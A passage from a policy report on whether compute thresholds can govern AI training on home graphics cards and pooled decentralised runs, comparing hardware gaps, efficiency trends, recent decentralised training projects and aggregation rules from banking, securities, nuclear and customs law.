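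A similar scale for computing could exempt single graphics cards and require only the most powerful machines to report to a database, as some proposals for tracking chips would. The daily check works for radio because the database needs only a device's location. Judging a training run would also require information about what the machine was computing.

### Boosters people had already bought

A signal booster picks up a weak mobile signal and retransmits it more strongly inside a house or car. A bad one can feed back on itself, like a microphone too close to a loudspeaker, and block other people's calls at a nearby phone mast. Many people had installed boosters without telling their carrier by the time the FCC adopted new rules in February 2013.

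The rules again put most of the work on manufacturers. New consumer boosters had to limit their own power and shut down if they began to feed back, and from March 2014 shops could sell only models that met the standard. Owners had to get their carrier's consent and register their boosters with it. The largest carriers agreed in advance to accept any approved model, so most buyers only had to fill in a form. People could keep an older booster if their carrier consented and they registered it.

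This brought a class of home devices under control without home inspections, but it depended on the carriers, which know their customers and can detect interference at their own masts. An internet provider also knows its customers, but it can't see what a graphics card is computing. Approval before sale would also miss the millions of cards that people already own, and no company could register them and consent to their use as the carriers did for old boosters.

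## How far apart are a home computer and a frontier training run?

A single graphics card is far slower than a frontier data centre, and lawmakers could base an exemption for personal computing on that gap. The gap is growing, but people can get many of a large model's abilities without training one themselves.

### One card and one data centre

If a good consumer GPU sustains 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, it would perform about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year of non-stop training. The assumed rate is about 30% of the peak for an RTX 4090, whose export rating implies about 330 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

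Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) put a leading data centre of December 2025 at about 3 × 10²⁰ effective FLOP/s, three million times as fast as the card. The data centre figure also assumes 30% of peak speed, but with 8-bit numbers.

The largest site has since doubled in speed. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis has the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s and a peak of 2.2 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations a second. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still called it the world's largest AI data centre, although New Carlisle has more power capacity. At 30% of its peak, the Memphis data centre would run at 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or 6.6 million times the speed of the card.

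| Training compute | One card at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | All of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 32 years | 2.5 minutes |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 years | 4 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 years | 42 hours |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 160,000 years | 9 days |

The last column overstates the computing power available to any one company, because three companies share the data centre. The middle column may understate the card's speed, since cards also work faster with 8-bit numbers and newer cards are faster. If a card bought in late 2026 sustains 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, Colossus 2 is 3.3 million times as fast, and the card still needs 16,000 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

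Most of this gap comes from spending. Colossus 2 cost an estimated $35.8 billion, enough to buy about 14 million graphics cards at $2,500 each. The gap is also widening. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, more than tripling each year. GPU performance at a given price has grown much more slowly, doubling about every two years, according to a trend cited in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023).

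A few useful models need very little training compute. Pilz and colleagues put an early version of AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, at 10²⁰ FLOP, and one card could do that in twelve days. Specialised models like this, or the drug-design tool MegaSyn, can therefore pose risks without a large training run.

### The same ability for less compute

Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less training compute, through better algorithms and better data. Researchers disagree widely about how fast this happens:

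- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold fall each year.
- *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold, working from the prices of running models instead of from training compute.
- Epoch AI gets about sixfold by comparing models' training compute with their scores on its capability index, which combines many tests.
- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold.
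- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has the highest of these estimates. MIRI is a research institute in Berkeley.

One common method is to pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and MIRI both do this. The line is often based on a handful of models, and MIRI also had to decide how much weight to give each level of ability.

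In Epoch AI's data, apparent progress in training efficiency can depend heavily on which models are compared. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026, scored about the same on the capability index as Grok 4 had six months earlier, with an estimated 1/86 of the training compute. But GPT-5 came out only a month after Grok 4 and scored slightly higher than both, with about an eighth of Grok 4's compute. Much of the apparent progress between Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 may therefore be a difference between companies.

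Training compute also leaves out the cost of running a model. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter pointed out that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, shift some of the cost from training to running.

The table below projects when a result that needs 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2026 would need less, if each rate held steady.

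| Yearly fall | Basis | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 × 10²¹ FLOP (one card for a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Low end of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Early 2030 | Mid-2033 | Late 2041 |
| 3 times | *The Price of Progress* | Early 2029 | Early 2031 | Mid-2036 |
| 6 times | Epoch AI's capability index | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 | Late 2032 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | Late 2027 | Late 2028 | Mid-2031 |
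| 60 times | MIRI | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 |

One card would still need about 320 years to produce a result that takes 10²⁴ FLOP. Doing the same computation on rented H100s, at the rent assumed earlier, would cost about $1.4 million, which a small company could pay. Companies would therefore achieve such results years before hobbyists.

The last column is the least reliable, because it extends each trend over a more than 30,000-fold fall. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to expect slower progress at home. It compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The Transformer was about 6 times as efficient with 10¹⁵ FLOP of training and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If many improvements work best at large scale, someone training a small model gains less from them. However, the experiments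 stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the estimates for larger models are extrapolations. Home cards will also get faster, which would bring the dates forward.

### From the frontier to a graphics card

Home users can download a model that a company has already trained, so they don't have to wait for training to become this cheap. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a person with a single gaming card such as the RTX 5090, then under $2,500, could run models that matched the best available anywhere six to twelve months earlier.

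The lag depends on the benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, OpenAI's o1 scored 52 in December 2024. Less than eight months later, a version of Qwen3 that could run on one card scored 53. Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer.

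Epoch AI's latest estimate of the lag for models that run on a single graphics card is still six to twelve months. Its newer measurements cover open-weight models of any size, the largest of which take up about a terabyte, some forty times the memory of an RTX 4090. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. Britain's AI Security Institute had found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

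Later scores on the Artificial Analysis index suggest that the lag for home computers has not grown. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time scored 60. *Birds Don't Fly Like Planes, Neither Does AI* (Tunguz) reports that Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 about two months after GLM-5.2 came out. The Qwen model has 27 billion parameters, fewer than some models in Epoch AI's single-card comparison.

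That would put a home-size model five to six months behind GPT-5.4, though the estimate rests on one index reported on an investor's blog. Tunguz also found that local models can be long-winded. One produced 993 tokens, or fragments of text, to reach a six-word answer.

### Using someone else's training

An open-weight model is already trained, so a user only has to run it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. A smaller model can run on one GPU, and after buying it the owner pays only for electricity.

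Fine-tuning costs little more. The 22-minute run in the first section used a few cents' worth of electricity. People can also remove an open-weight model's guardrails, the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. When a model runs only on a company's own servers, the company can add safeguards later or cut off a customer, but it can't do either with a copy on somebody's computer.

Distilling a large model into a smaller one can save a great deal of compute. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an earlier language model, BERT, using 3% of the training compute. If the same ratio held for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the distilled model would still need 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 950 years on one card.

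At home, distillation therefore usually means fine-tuning an existing small model on a larger one's answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, using answers from its own large model, R1. The fine-tuned model scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, while Qwen's own version of that size scored 47%. DeepSeek produced the answers with far more computing power than a hobbyist has, but anyone could then download the finished model and run it on one graphics card.

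### Wider access and a higher frontier

Pilz and colleagues explain why cheaper training can help individuals without letting them catch up. They describe a model's performance, *p*, as depending on the money spent on compute, *i*:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here *f*ₕ converts money into operations, and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance. Better hardware improves the first, and better algorithms improve the second. Either improvement has two effects:

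- The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.
- The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, and this helps large developers as well as small ones.

Suppose algorithms become ten times as efficient in a year. The home card's 3 × 10²¹ FLOP would then achieve what 3 × 10²² FLOP did before. A company that repeated a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would get the equivalent of 5 × 10²⁷, so it would still be about 160,000 times ahead. If it also used five times as much compute, in line with the recent growth of the largest training runs, it would be about 800,000 times ahead.

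Large developers should therefore usually discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones, followed by smaller companies and eventually individuals. The delay gives governments some time to prepare, and by the time others catch up, the large developers have better models to use for defence. Secret improvements can lengthen their lead, but publishing a model's parameters can end it immediately for that model.

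A lead in compute matters less when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger model adds almost nothing. If a harmful task has a similar ceiling, an individual needs only a model that is good enough.

Defence may also fail even when the defenders have the better model. Pilz and colleagues worry most about biotechnology, where a very capable model might not find a cure for something that a weaker model helped to design. The problem is milder in software. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

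### Today's frontier and yesterday's dangers

The claim that an individual cannot match the frontier of the day is well supported, at least for someone training alone on one machine. It holds even under the fastest estimate of how quickly the compute needed for training is falling, because the same efficiency gains help the companies at the frontier.

Individuals may still reach abilities that people once considered dangerous. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, above the level at which the EU now presumes systemic risk. The June 2023 version scored 31% on GPQA Diamond. A year later, Google's Gemma 2 27B scored 36% and could run on a single gaming card. GPT-4 may never have posed a systemic risk, but a threshold on training compute would not have kept its level of ability out of people's homes.

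A government that wants to keep a dangerous ability from spreading therefore has a reason to act before anyone trains or releases a model that has it. Barnett argues that afterwards the government would have to monitor even small clusters that could run the model, which would be much harder than monitoring large training runs. If the model could run on a gaming card, that monitoring would have to extend to personal computers. Barnett also thinks limits on compute would probably become unworkable if one consumer GPU were enough to *train* a catastrophically dangerous model.

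## Can pooled personal machines train a frontier model?

One graphics card would need tens of thousands of years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, but people own millions of cards. At the assumed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per card, about 116,000 cards could do it in 100 days if they lost no time coordinating. With ordinary training methods, they would lose nearly all their time to coordination, because the machines exchange results after every step and home internet connections are slow. Engineers have found ways to exchange far less data, and several groups have trained models with billions of parameters over the internet.

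### Distributed and decentralised training

In distributed training, one organisation trains a model across several sites. In decentralised training, many independent contributors train one model on their own machines, connected over the internet. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, urge policymakers to distinguish between the two, because people often use the terms interchangeably.

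The two kinds of training are easy to confuse because both use the same methods to send less data between machines. The word "distributed" adds to the confusion, because engineers used to apply it to any training on several chips, and every large model is now trained that way.

Training across a company's data centres differs from decentralised training in who takes part and why. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. Companies have a strong reason to do this, because it is hard to get enough electricity for a frontier run in one place. A regulator still has only one company to deal with, and each site is still large. A decentralised run could have thousands of participants in dozens of countries, and perhaps nobody in charge. A company's success in linking data centres is therefore weak evidence that individuals could train a frontier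 model by pooling their personal computers.

### Five thousand years of uploading

The simplest way to share out training works like this:

1. Every machine starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each machine takes its own share of a batch of text and calculates how the parameters should change.
3. The machines exchange these changes and average them.
4. Each machine updates its copy, and they all begin the next batch.

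Inside a data centre, a whole update can take less than a second. Epoch AI calculated how long machines would take to exchange their changes to a model at 60 megabits a second, a typical home upload speed. It used a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and needed about 235,000 updates. Sending and receiving 671 billion 32-bit numbers would take about eight days per update, or roughly 5,000 years in all. Adding machines would not shorten this, because each would still have to exchange a full set of changes.

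At that speed, the largest model that machines could train while finishing each exchange within ten minutes would have about 600 million parameters, roughly a third the size of the one in the 22-minute run. The machines would also run out of memory on larger models, since each has to hold a complete copy. The 671-billion-parameter model would need more than ten terabytes, over 400 times the memory of an RTX 4090.

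### How to send less

One remedy is to exchange results less often. The 2023 paper "DiLoCo: Distributed Low-Communication Training of Language Models" describes a method in which each machine trains alone for many steps and then shares only the total change to its copy of the model. It reports that machines could work alone for up to 500 steps with a small loss of quality, which cuts the traffic about 500-fold.

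Machines can also compress what they share. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each participant trained alone for 30 steps, then sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, rounded to two bits each. Each participant kept a record of what it had left out and carried most of that into later updates, so that small changes could build up until they were large enough to send. Compression made each update more than 146 times smaller. Because participants also sent updates only once every 30 steps, each uploaded over 4,000 times less than if it had sent every change after every step.

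Neither remedy solves the memory problem. Pluralis Research, a start-up, splits the model itself, so that each machine holds a few layers and passes its results to a machine holding the next few. A home graphics card can help train a model much too large for its own memory. The machines have to exchange data constantly, but Pluralis makes these messages about 100 times smaller. The method also suits large models, because computation grows faster than traffic as the layers get wider.

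In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) give each block of layers its own training goal, so a machine can improve its block without waiting for the others. On a small text-prediction test, their model did almost as well as one they trained in the ordinary way. In a simulation, quality fell sharply when fewer than about 60% of the updates arrived in time. They have tested this method only on small models.

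### What it costs in efficiency

Some of the loss is idle time. Participants in Covenant-72B trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so they were busy roughly 94.5% of the time. Participants in INTELLECT-1, an earlier run by the start-up Prime Intellect, were busy about 82% of the time. Pluralis found that its latest run processed 63% as much text as an ordinary H100 cluster with the same rated computing power.

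Training on pooled machines also makes less progress per operation, because the machines' copies of the model drift apart while they work alone. Averaging those copies produces a worse model than training in step would have. Epoch AI cites experiments in which training on eight machines or clusters instead of one reduced the model's quality as much as cutting the training compute by a third. Extending that trend from eight participants to 10,000 is a long extrapolation, but it suggests that they would need about six times as much compute as a data centre for the same result.

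If the sixfold estimate is right, a pool that used 10²⁶ FLOP would train a model about as good as one a data centre could train with 1.7 × 10²⁵. A FLOP threshold would therefore be stricter for pools than for companies, because it would apply to pools' models at a lower level of capability.

### The largest runs so far

The table lists the main decentralised training runs. The compute figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B come from a standard rule of thumb, six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

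| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 32.7% |
| Consilience 40B (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 67.1% |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research, 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² FLOP | – |

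Consilience did no better than guessing. Nous Research had mainly wanted to show that such a run was possible. It announced in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that it would now concentrate on quality, training several models at once.

Covenant-72B is the most impressive of the four. It scored slightly higher on MMLU than Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text, but did worse on some other tests. Lidin and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the data and training recipes. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *ImportAI 449* that the run used roughly 160 chips, and he considers it a long way from the frontier.

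Pluralis trained an 8-billion-parameter model in 2025. The 2026 model in the table is a different one, and *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company opened most of its training to the public. The team measured success by how closely the model's training error followed that of a similar model trained on an ordinary cluster. The publicly trained model's error was slightly higher.

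A larger run may have followed. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported in April that a team planned to start training a trillion-parameter model in May. Training it on as much text as was used for Covenant-72B would take about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Who contributed?

Most of this computing did not come from people's homes. Each participant in Covenant-72B was expected to supply at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are data-centre chips. About 17 participants contributed at any one time, and at least 70 over the whole run. They earned rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network, after software checked whether each update improved the model. INTELLECT-1 used up to 14 groups of eight H100s and admitted only approved participants. Nous Research's *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA* shows that the company also planned to screen contributors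 to its test network, where Consilience trained.

Pluralis-8B came much closer to personal computing. The company barred the most powerful data-centre chips, and 55% of the 330 outside machines had an RTX 4090 or 5090 gaming card. But contributors needed 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory to join, and the median machine had 504. Gaming computers rarely have a tenth of that median, so servers probably held many of these cards.

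Pluralis also supplied much of the hardware itself. It ran 44 of its own machines alongside at most 60 from outside, and kept the first and last parts of the model only on its own machines. The machines running those two parts alone accounted for about 30% of the run's rated computing power.

Pluralis received requests to join the run from 612 internet addresses, but 404 of them never got in, mostly because the run was full. It limited the number of participants partly because copies of the same layers tend to drift apart when there are too many.

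A server belonging to Pluralis also decided which machines could join the run, assigned each to a part of the model, and could shut one out by refusing to renew its credentials. Another service recorded which machines were present. Pluralis could presumably have put the whole model together, because it had machines working on every part and saved regular copies, although Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever holds the whole model. A regulator looking for somebody responsible would therefore have found a company with a list of participants.

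### Epoch AI's forecast

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier runs. The compute used by decentralised runs had grown faster, by about 20 times a year since 2020, compared with 5 times for frontier runs. If both rates held, decentralised runs would catch up around mid-2031.

Epoch AI doubted that they would hold for so long. It expected engineers to overcome the slow connections but thought organisers would struggle to gather enough computers. It used two existing networks to estimate how many they might get.

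Folding@home uses volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins move. At its peak it reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, more than the 500 fastest supercomputers of the time combined. A pool running at that speed for 100 days could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. Kryś and colleagues warn against applying the figure directly to training, which is a very different kind of work. Folding@home's computers, like those that volunteers used to search for encryption keys, could work mostly independently of one another.

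The other network is Bitcoin, whose equipment Epoch AI valued at about $30 billion. The same money would buy a data centre of about one gigawatt, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Bitcoin's specialised chips can't train AI models, so the comparison only shows how much people might invest in a network that paid them. Companies with warehouses of machines own much of the equipment. In total, it cost less than Colossus 2.

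Epoch AI concluded from these examples that decentralised networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, but that their training runs would not catch up with the frontier this decade.

The lower estimate may be too low, because Folding@home's record dates from 2020 and graphics cards have improved a great deal since then. According to Kryś and colleagues, about 280,000 graphics processors performed most of the computation. If the same number of cards each sustained 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, they would perform about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. That is above the threshold in the three American state laws, though the sixfold loss would reduce the effective total to about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Volunteers would also have to sustain Folding@home's peak level of participation for months and pay for the electricity.

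### What happened in 2026

The first year's evidence supports Epoch AI's conclusion better than it supports the growth rate. Twentyfold growth would have produced a run of around 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B, which its developers described in March as the largest decentralised run to date, used a twentieth of that compute, less than twice what Consilience used. However, one year is a short test, and a single successful trillion-parameter run would nearly restore the trend.

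The gap to the frontier has not visibly narrowed. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 1,000 times the compute of Covenant-72B. Companies don't always publish their compute figures, so the true gap is probably wider.

It is hard for a pool to compete even with a project that runs on donated computing power. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced an open research model that relies on a gift of computing power from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori. The model uses 23 billion of its parameters at a time and was due to finish pre-training on 1 December, after 18 trillion tokens. That comes to about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B used.

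Decentralised training runs are much closer to fixed legal thresholds than to the frontier. Covenant-72B's training compute is already well above the EU's threshold of 10²³ FLOP for general-purpose models. If decentralised runs grew 20-fold a year from that level, they would reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in spring 2027 and 10²⁶ FLOP around the end of that year. If they grew fivefold a year, they would reach those levels in early 2028 and mid-2029.

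### Do compute thresholds fall?

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, thinks compute thresholds were always a poor basis for lasting rules. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written soon after OpenAI released its o1 models in 2024, he argues that any fixed threshold quickly goes out of date, and that training across many sites weakens it further. If data centres had to identify only their largest customers, a developer could split a training run among several sites and stay below the limit at each.

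This is a strong objection to rules that look at one site at a time, as Executive Order 14110 did with clusters. It is weaker against California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, which count compute by model. Spreading out a training run wouldn't make it lawful under those rules, though the run might be harder to notice.

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that, according to researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, only about a dozen companies own data centres able to supply a frontier training run, even if the run is split across several sites. Officials could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers already know which customers rent a lot of computing power.

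Ball and Transformer disagree less than their titles suggest. Both use "decentralised" mainly to mean training across data centres, which this report calls distributed training. Ball thinks a pool like Folding@home is unlikely. Transformer quotes Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, who considered frontier training on a network of ordinary computers almost impossible because the internet was too slow and unreliable. In a later forecast, Epoch AI was more optimistic about the engineering, and the 2026 runs support that view, at least for models of modest size.

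In the MIRI study *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) considers how clusters that are each below a registration limit could together exceed a limit on training. Rahman recommends thresholds for a cluster's memory as well as its computing power.

Transformer's "yet" refers to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that score well. Most of the work is producing the attempts, which machines can do with little communication. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way to refine an existing model into INTELLECT-2, though Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which the result seemed worse than the original. Nous Research had more success with Hermes 4.3, which it made by further training an existing model on 24 groups of machines over the internet. This version outperformed the one that Nous trained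 in the ordinary way. If companies come to spend most of their compute on this later stage of training, pools could do more of the training that makes a model capable.

### Why people want it to work

Supporters see decentralised training as a way to keep a few companies from controlling AI. The academic survey *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) calls it a more democratic way to build language models. Kryś and colleagues add that it could draw on private data, such as conversations or recordings from cars, that people would never give to an AI company. With suitable safeguards, each owner could train on the data at home and share only the resulting changes to the model. Clark imagines people running pooled models on their own devices while companies keep larger, proprietary ones in the cloud.

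Kryś and colleagues also describe a danger in the same design. If a network had no central operator, the authorities would have nobody to order to stop a training run or switch off a harmful model running on it. They found in 2025 that no training system was fully decentralised yet. Pluralis's system, one of the leading ones, still had a gatekeeper in 2026, so it was not fully decentralised either.

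Control can also stay concentrated when the computers are spread out. In April 2026 Covenant AI left Bittensor, the network on which it had trained its 72-billion-parameter model. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, called the network's promise that no single entity controlled it "a lie", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%*.

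## How could a limit survive splitting and pooling?

To cover a model that thousands of people train together, a law has to add up their contributions. Banking, securities, nuclear and customs law all have aggregation rules, but the rules differ in what counts toward the total and what officials must prove.

### Split deposits

When an American bank adds up a customer's cash transactions for the day, eCFR's *Aggregation* treats all of the bank's domestic branches as one institution, so splitting cash between branches doesn't keep the customer under the reporting limit. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) gives the example of a man who deposits $5,000 in cash into his own account and later that day $6,000 into his employer's. A bank that is aware of both deposits must treat them as $11,000, which is over the $10,000 limit. FinCEN also considered a customer who wired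 money through two agents of one licensed company. Neither agent knew about the other's transaction, but the company knew about both and has the duty to report them.

The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* bans structuring, attempting it, or helping someone else do it, but only when the person means to avoid the report. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender was also breaking another federal law or taking part in a pattern of illegal activity worth more than $100,000 in a year.

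Waldemar Ratzlaf, who owed money to a Nevada casino, went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each to avoid the report. In January 1994 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the government had not proved that he knew splitting the money was illegal. Later that year Congress removed that requirement, so prosecutors only had to prove that a person intended to avoid the report.

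A similar test of purpose for computing would protect a student who trains a model in several sessions because she needs her computer in between. It would also not cover volunteers who joined a pool without thinking about a threshold, so a ban on structuring alone cannot deal with pooling.

The $10,000 figure dates from 1970, when it was worth about eight times as much as it is now. *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026) describes calls in Congress to raise it, and *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the Treasury is considering higher thresholds. Inflation has pushed more ordinary transactions over the limit, much as cheaper computing pushes more harmless projects over a fixed FLOP limit.

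### Investors who act together

Under American securities law, an investor who acquires more than 5% of a public company's shares must disclose it. If several investors act as a group in buying, holding or selling the shares, the law treats them as one person and adds up their holdings, as the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Request for Revised Guidance for Determining “Group” Status of Investors* (2026) explains. This doesn't require proof that anyone meant to avoid the threshold. Six investors who each own 1% would have to disclose their shares if they acted as a group, because together they own 6%.

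Officials must show that the investors acted together. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), the investors need not have a written agreement or even intend to form a group. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) said in 2023 that investors don't form a group merely by discussing a company or announcing how they will vote. It said they may form one if a large shareholder privately tells others about its upcoming disclosure so that they will buy shares first, and they do. Once a group exists, anything a member buys counts towards the group's total, but shares that members sell to one another aren't counted twice. Each member has its own duty to report.

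The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a research group whose members come from finance, law and universities, thinks this test is too vague. If two fund managers discuss a company and each then independently decides to buy its shares, they can't be sure they won't later be called a group. Some investors therefore now only listen in such conversations. The committee wants the SEC to require evidence of an agreement.

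Volunteers in a training pool would be easier to classify than investors, because each installs a program made to contribute to a particular model. The committee's objection would matter more for researchers who swap advice on a forum and then train similar models separately. A group rule for computing should not treat people as a group merely because they share ideas, data or software.

### One locked door

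Hospitals and factories keep radioactive material in many small sources, which a thief could collect and combine. eCFR's *Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2 Quantities of Radioactive Material* (2013) counts sources together if someone could reach them by breaching a single physical barrier, and it doesn't require proof of the owner's intent. NCDHHS, North Carolina's health department, gives a locked door at the entrance to a storage room as an example of such a barrier.

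The rule also counts different materials together. The owner divides the amount of each material by its threshold and adds the results, and the security duties apply if the sum reaches 1. The threshold is 1 terabecquerel (a unit of radioactivity) for caesium-137 and 0.8 for iridium-192. For a room with 0.6 terabecquerels of caesium and 0.4 of iridium, the sum is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so the owner must check the background of anyone with unescorted access. If the owner kept the two materials in separately locked rooms, neither room would reach the threshold.

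The same arithmetic could help an AI law with more than one threshold. Executive Order 14110 set two, 10²⁶ FLOP in general and 10²³ for biological data. If a developer trained one model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on ordinary text and 6 × 10²² on DNA, the ratios to those thresholds would be 0.5 and 0.6. They add up to 1.1, so the model would be covered although neither part reached its own threshold.

The barrier test would miss a thousand graphics cards in a thousand houses, since each card is behind a different front door. A closer equivalent for computing would count all the machines that one person can direct over the internet. Pluralis's server directed every machine in its run, so all of them would have counted.

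### A billion parcels

Until 2025, a person in the United States could import goods worth up to $800 a day without paying duty. An aggregation rule counted everything the person imported that day toward the limit. The exemption also excluded any order that a seller had split into several parcels to qualify.

Online shops could use the exemption without dividing orders, because they posted goods from warehouses in China directly to millions of customers who had each ordered one dress or one phone case. According to government figures, the number of exempt parcels rose from 134 million in 2015 to 1.36 billion in 2024. Most were worth far less than $800, so a somewhat lower limit would have made little difference.

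President Trump suspended the exemption for goods from China and Hong Kong in May 2025, and for the rest of the world that August. Congress has separately repealed it, effective July 2027. Dozens of foreign postal services temporarily stopped accepting parcels bound for the United States, which hurt small traders who had nothing to do with the Chinese warehouses.

The customs rule counted by buyer, although the large businesses were the sellers, and BIS's annual cap on small export orders leaves a similar gap. A yearly FLOP allowance for each household would have the same weakness, because an organiser could combine a million allowances without anyone lying or splitting anything. The limit has to count all the compute that goes into a model, whoever contributes it.

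### A draft rule for pooled training

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already count compute by model, but neither says clearly what happens when the machines belong to many people. A law that borrowed from the rules above might have four clauses:

1. A model's training compute includes everything that one person, or several people acting together, did to train it, regardless of who owned the machines, where they were and how long it took.
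2. People act together if they knowingly contribute to training the same model. Somebody who downloads a finished model and modifies it independently is not acting together with its developer.
3. The organiser must obtain any licence before the total reaches the threshold. An organiser is anyone who decides which machines may join or who combines their results.
4. A contributor breaks the law only by continuing after learning that the run needs a licence and doesn't have one.

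The second clause protects most people who train at home, because they would not inherit the original developer's compute.

Distillation is harder to deal with. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on developers who train a large model, never release it, and use it to teach a smaller one that falls below the threshold. A law could count the larger model's compute toward the smaller model's total whenever the same people trained both. If it did so in every case, a hobbyist who fine-tuned a small model on a commercial chatbot's answers could be legally classified as a frontier developer.

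### A thousand volunteers

Suppose 1,000 people each lend a graphics card to a training run for 100 days. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, each card performs about 8.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and together they perform 8.6 × 10²³. That is nearly twice the compute used to train Covenant-72B. It is also more than eight times the EU's threshold for general-purpose models, though each volunteer contributes less than 1% of that threshold. The pool would still be far below the American thresholds, since it would take about 32 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

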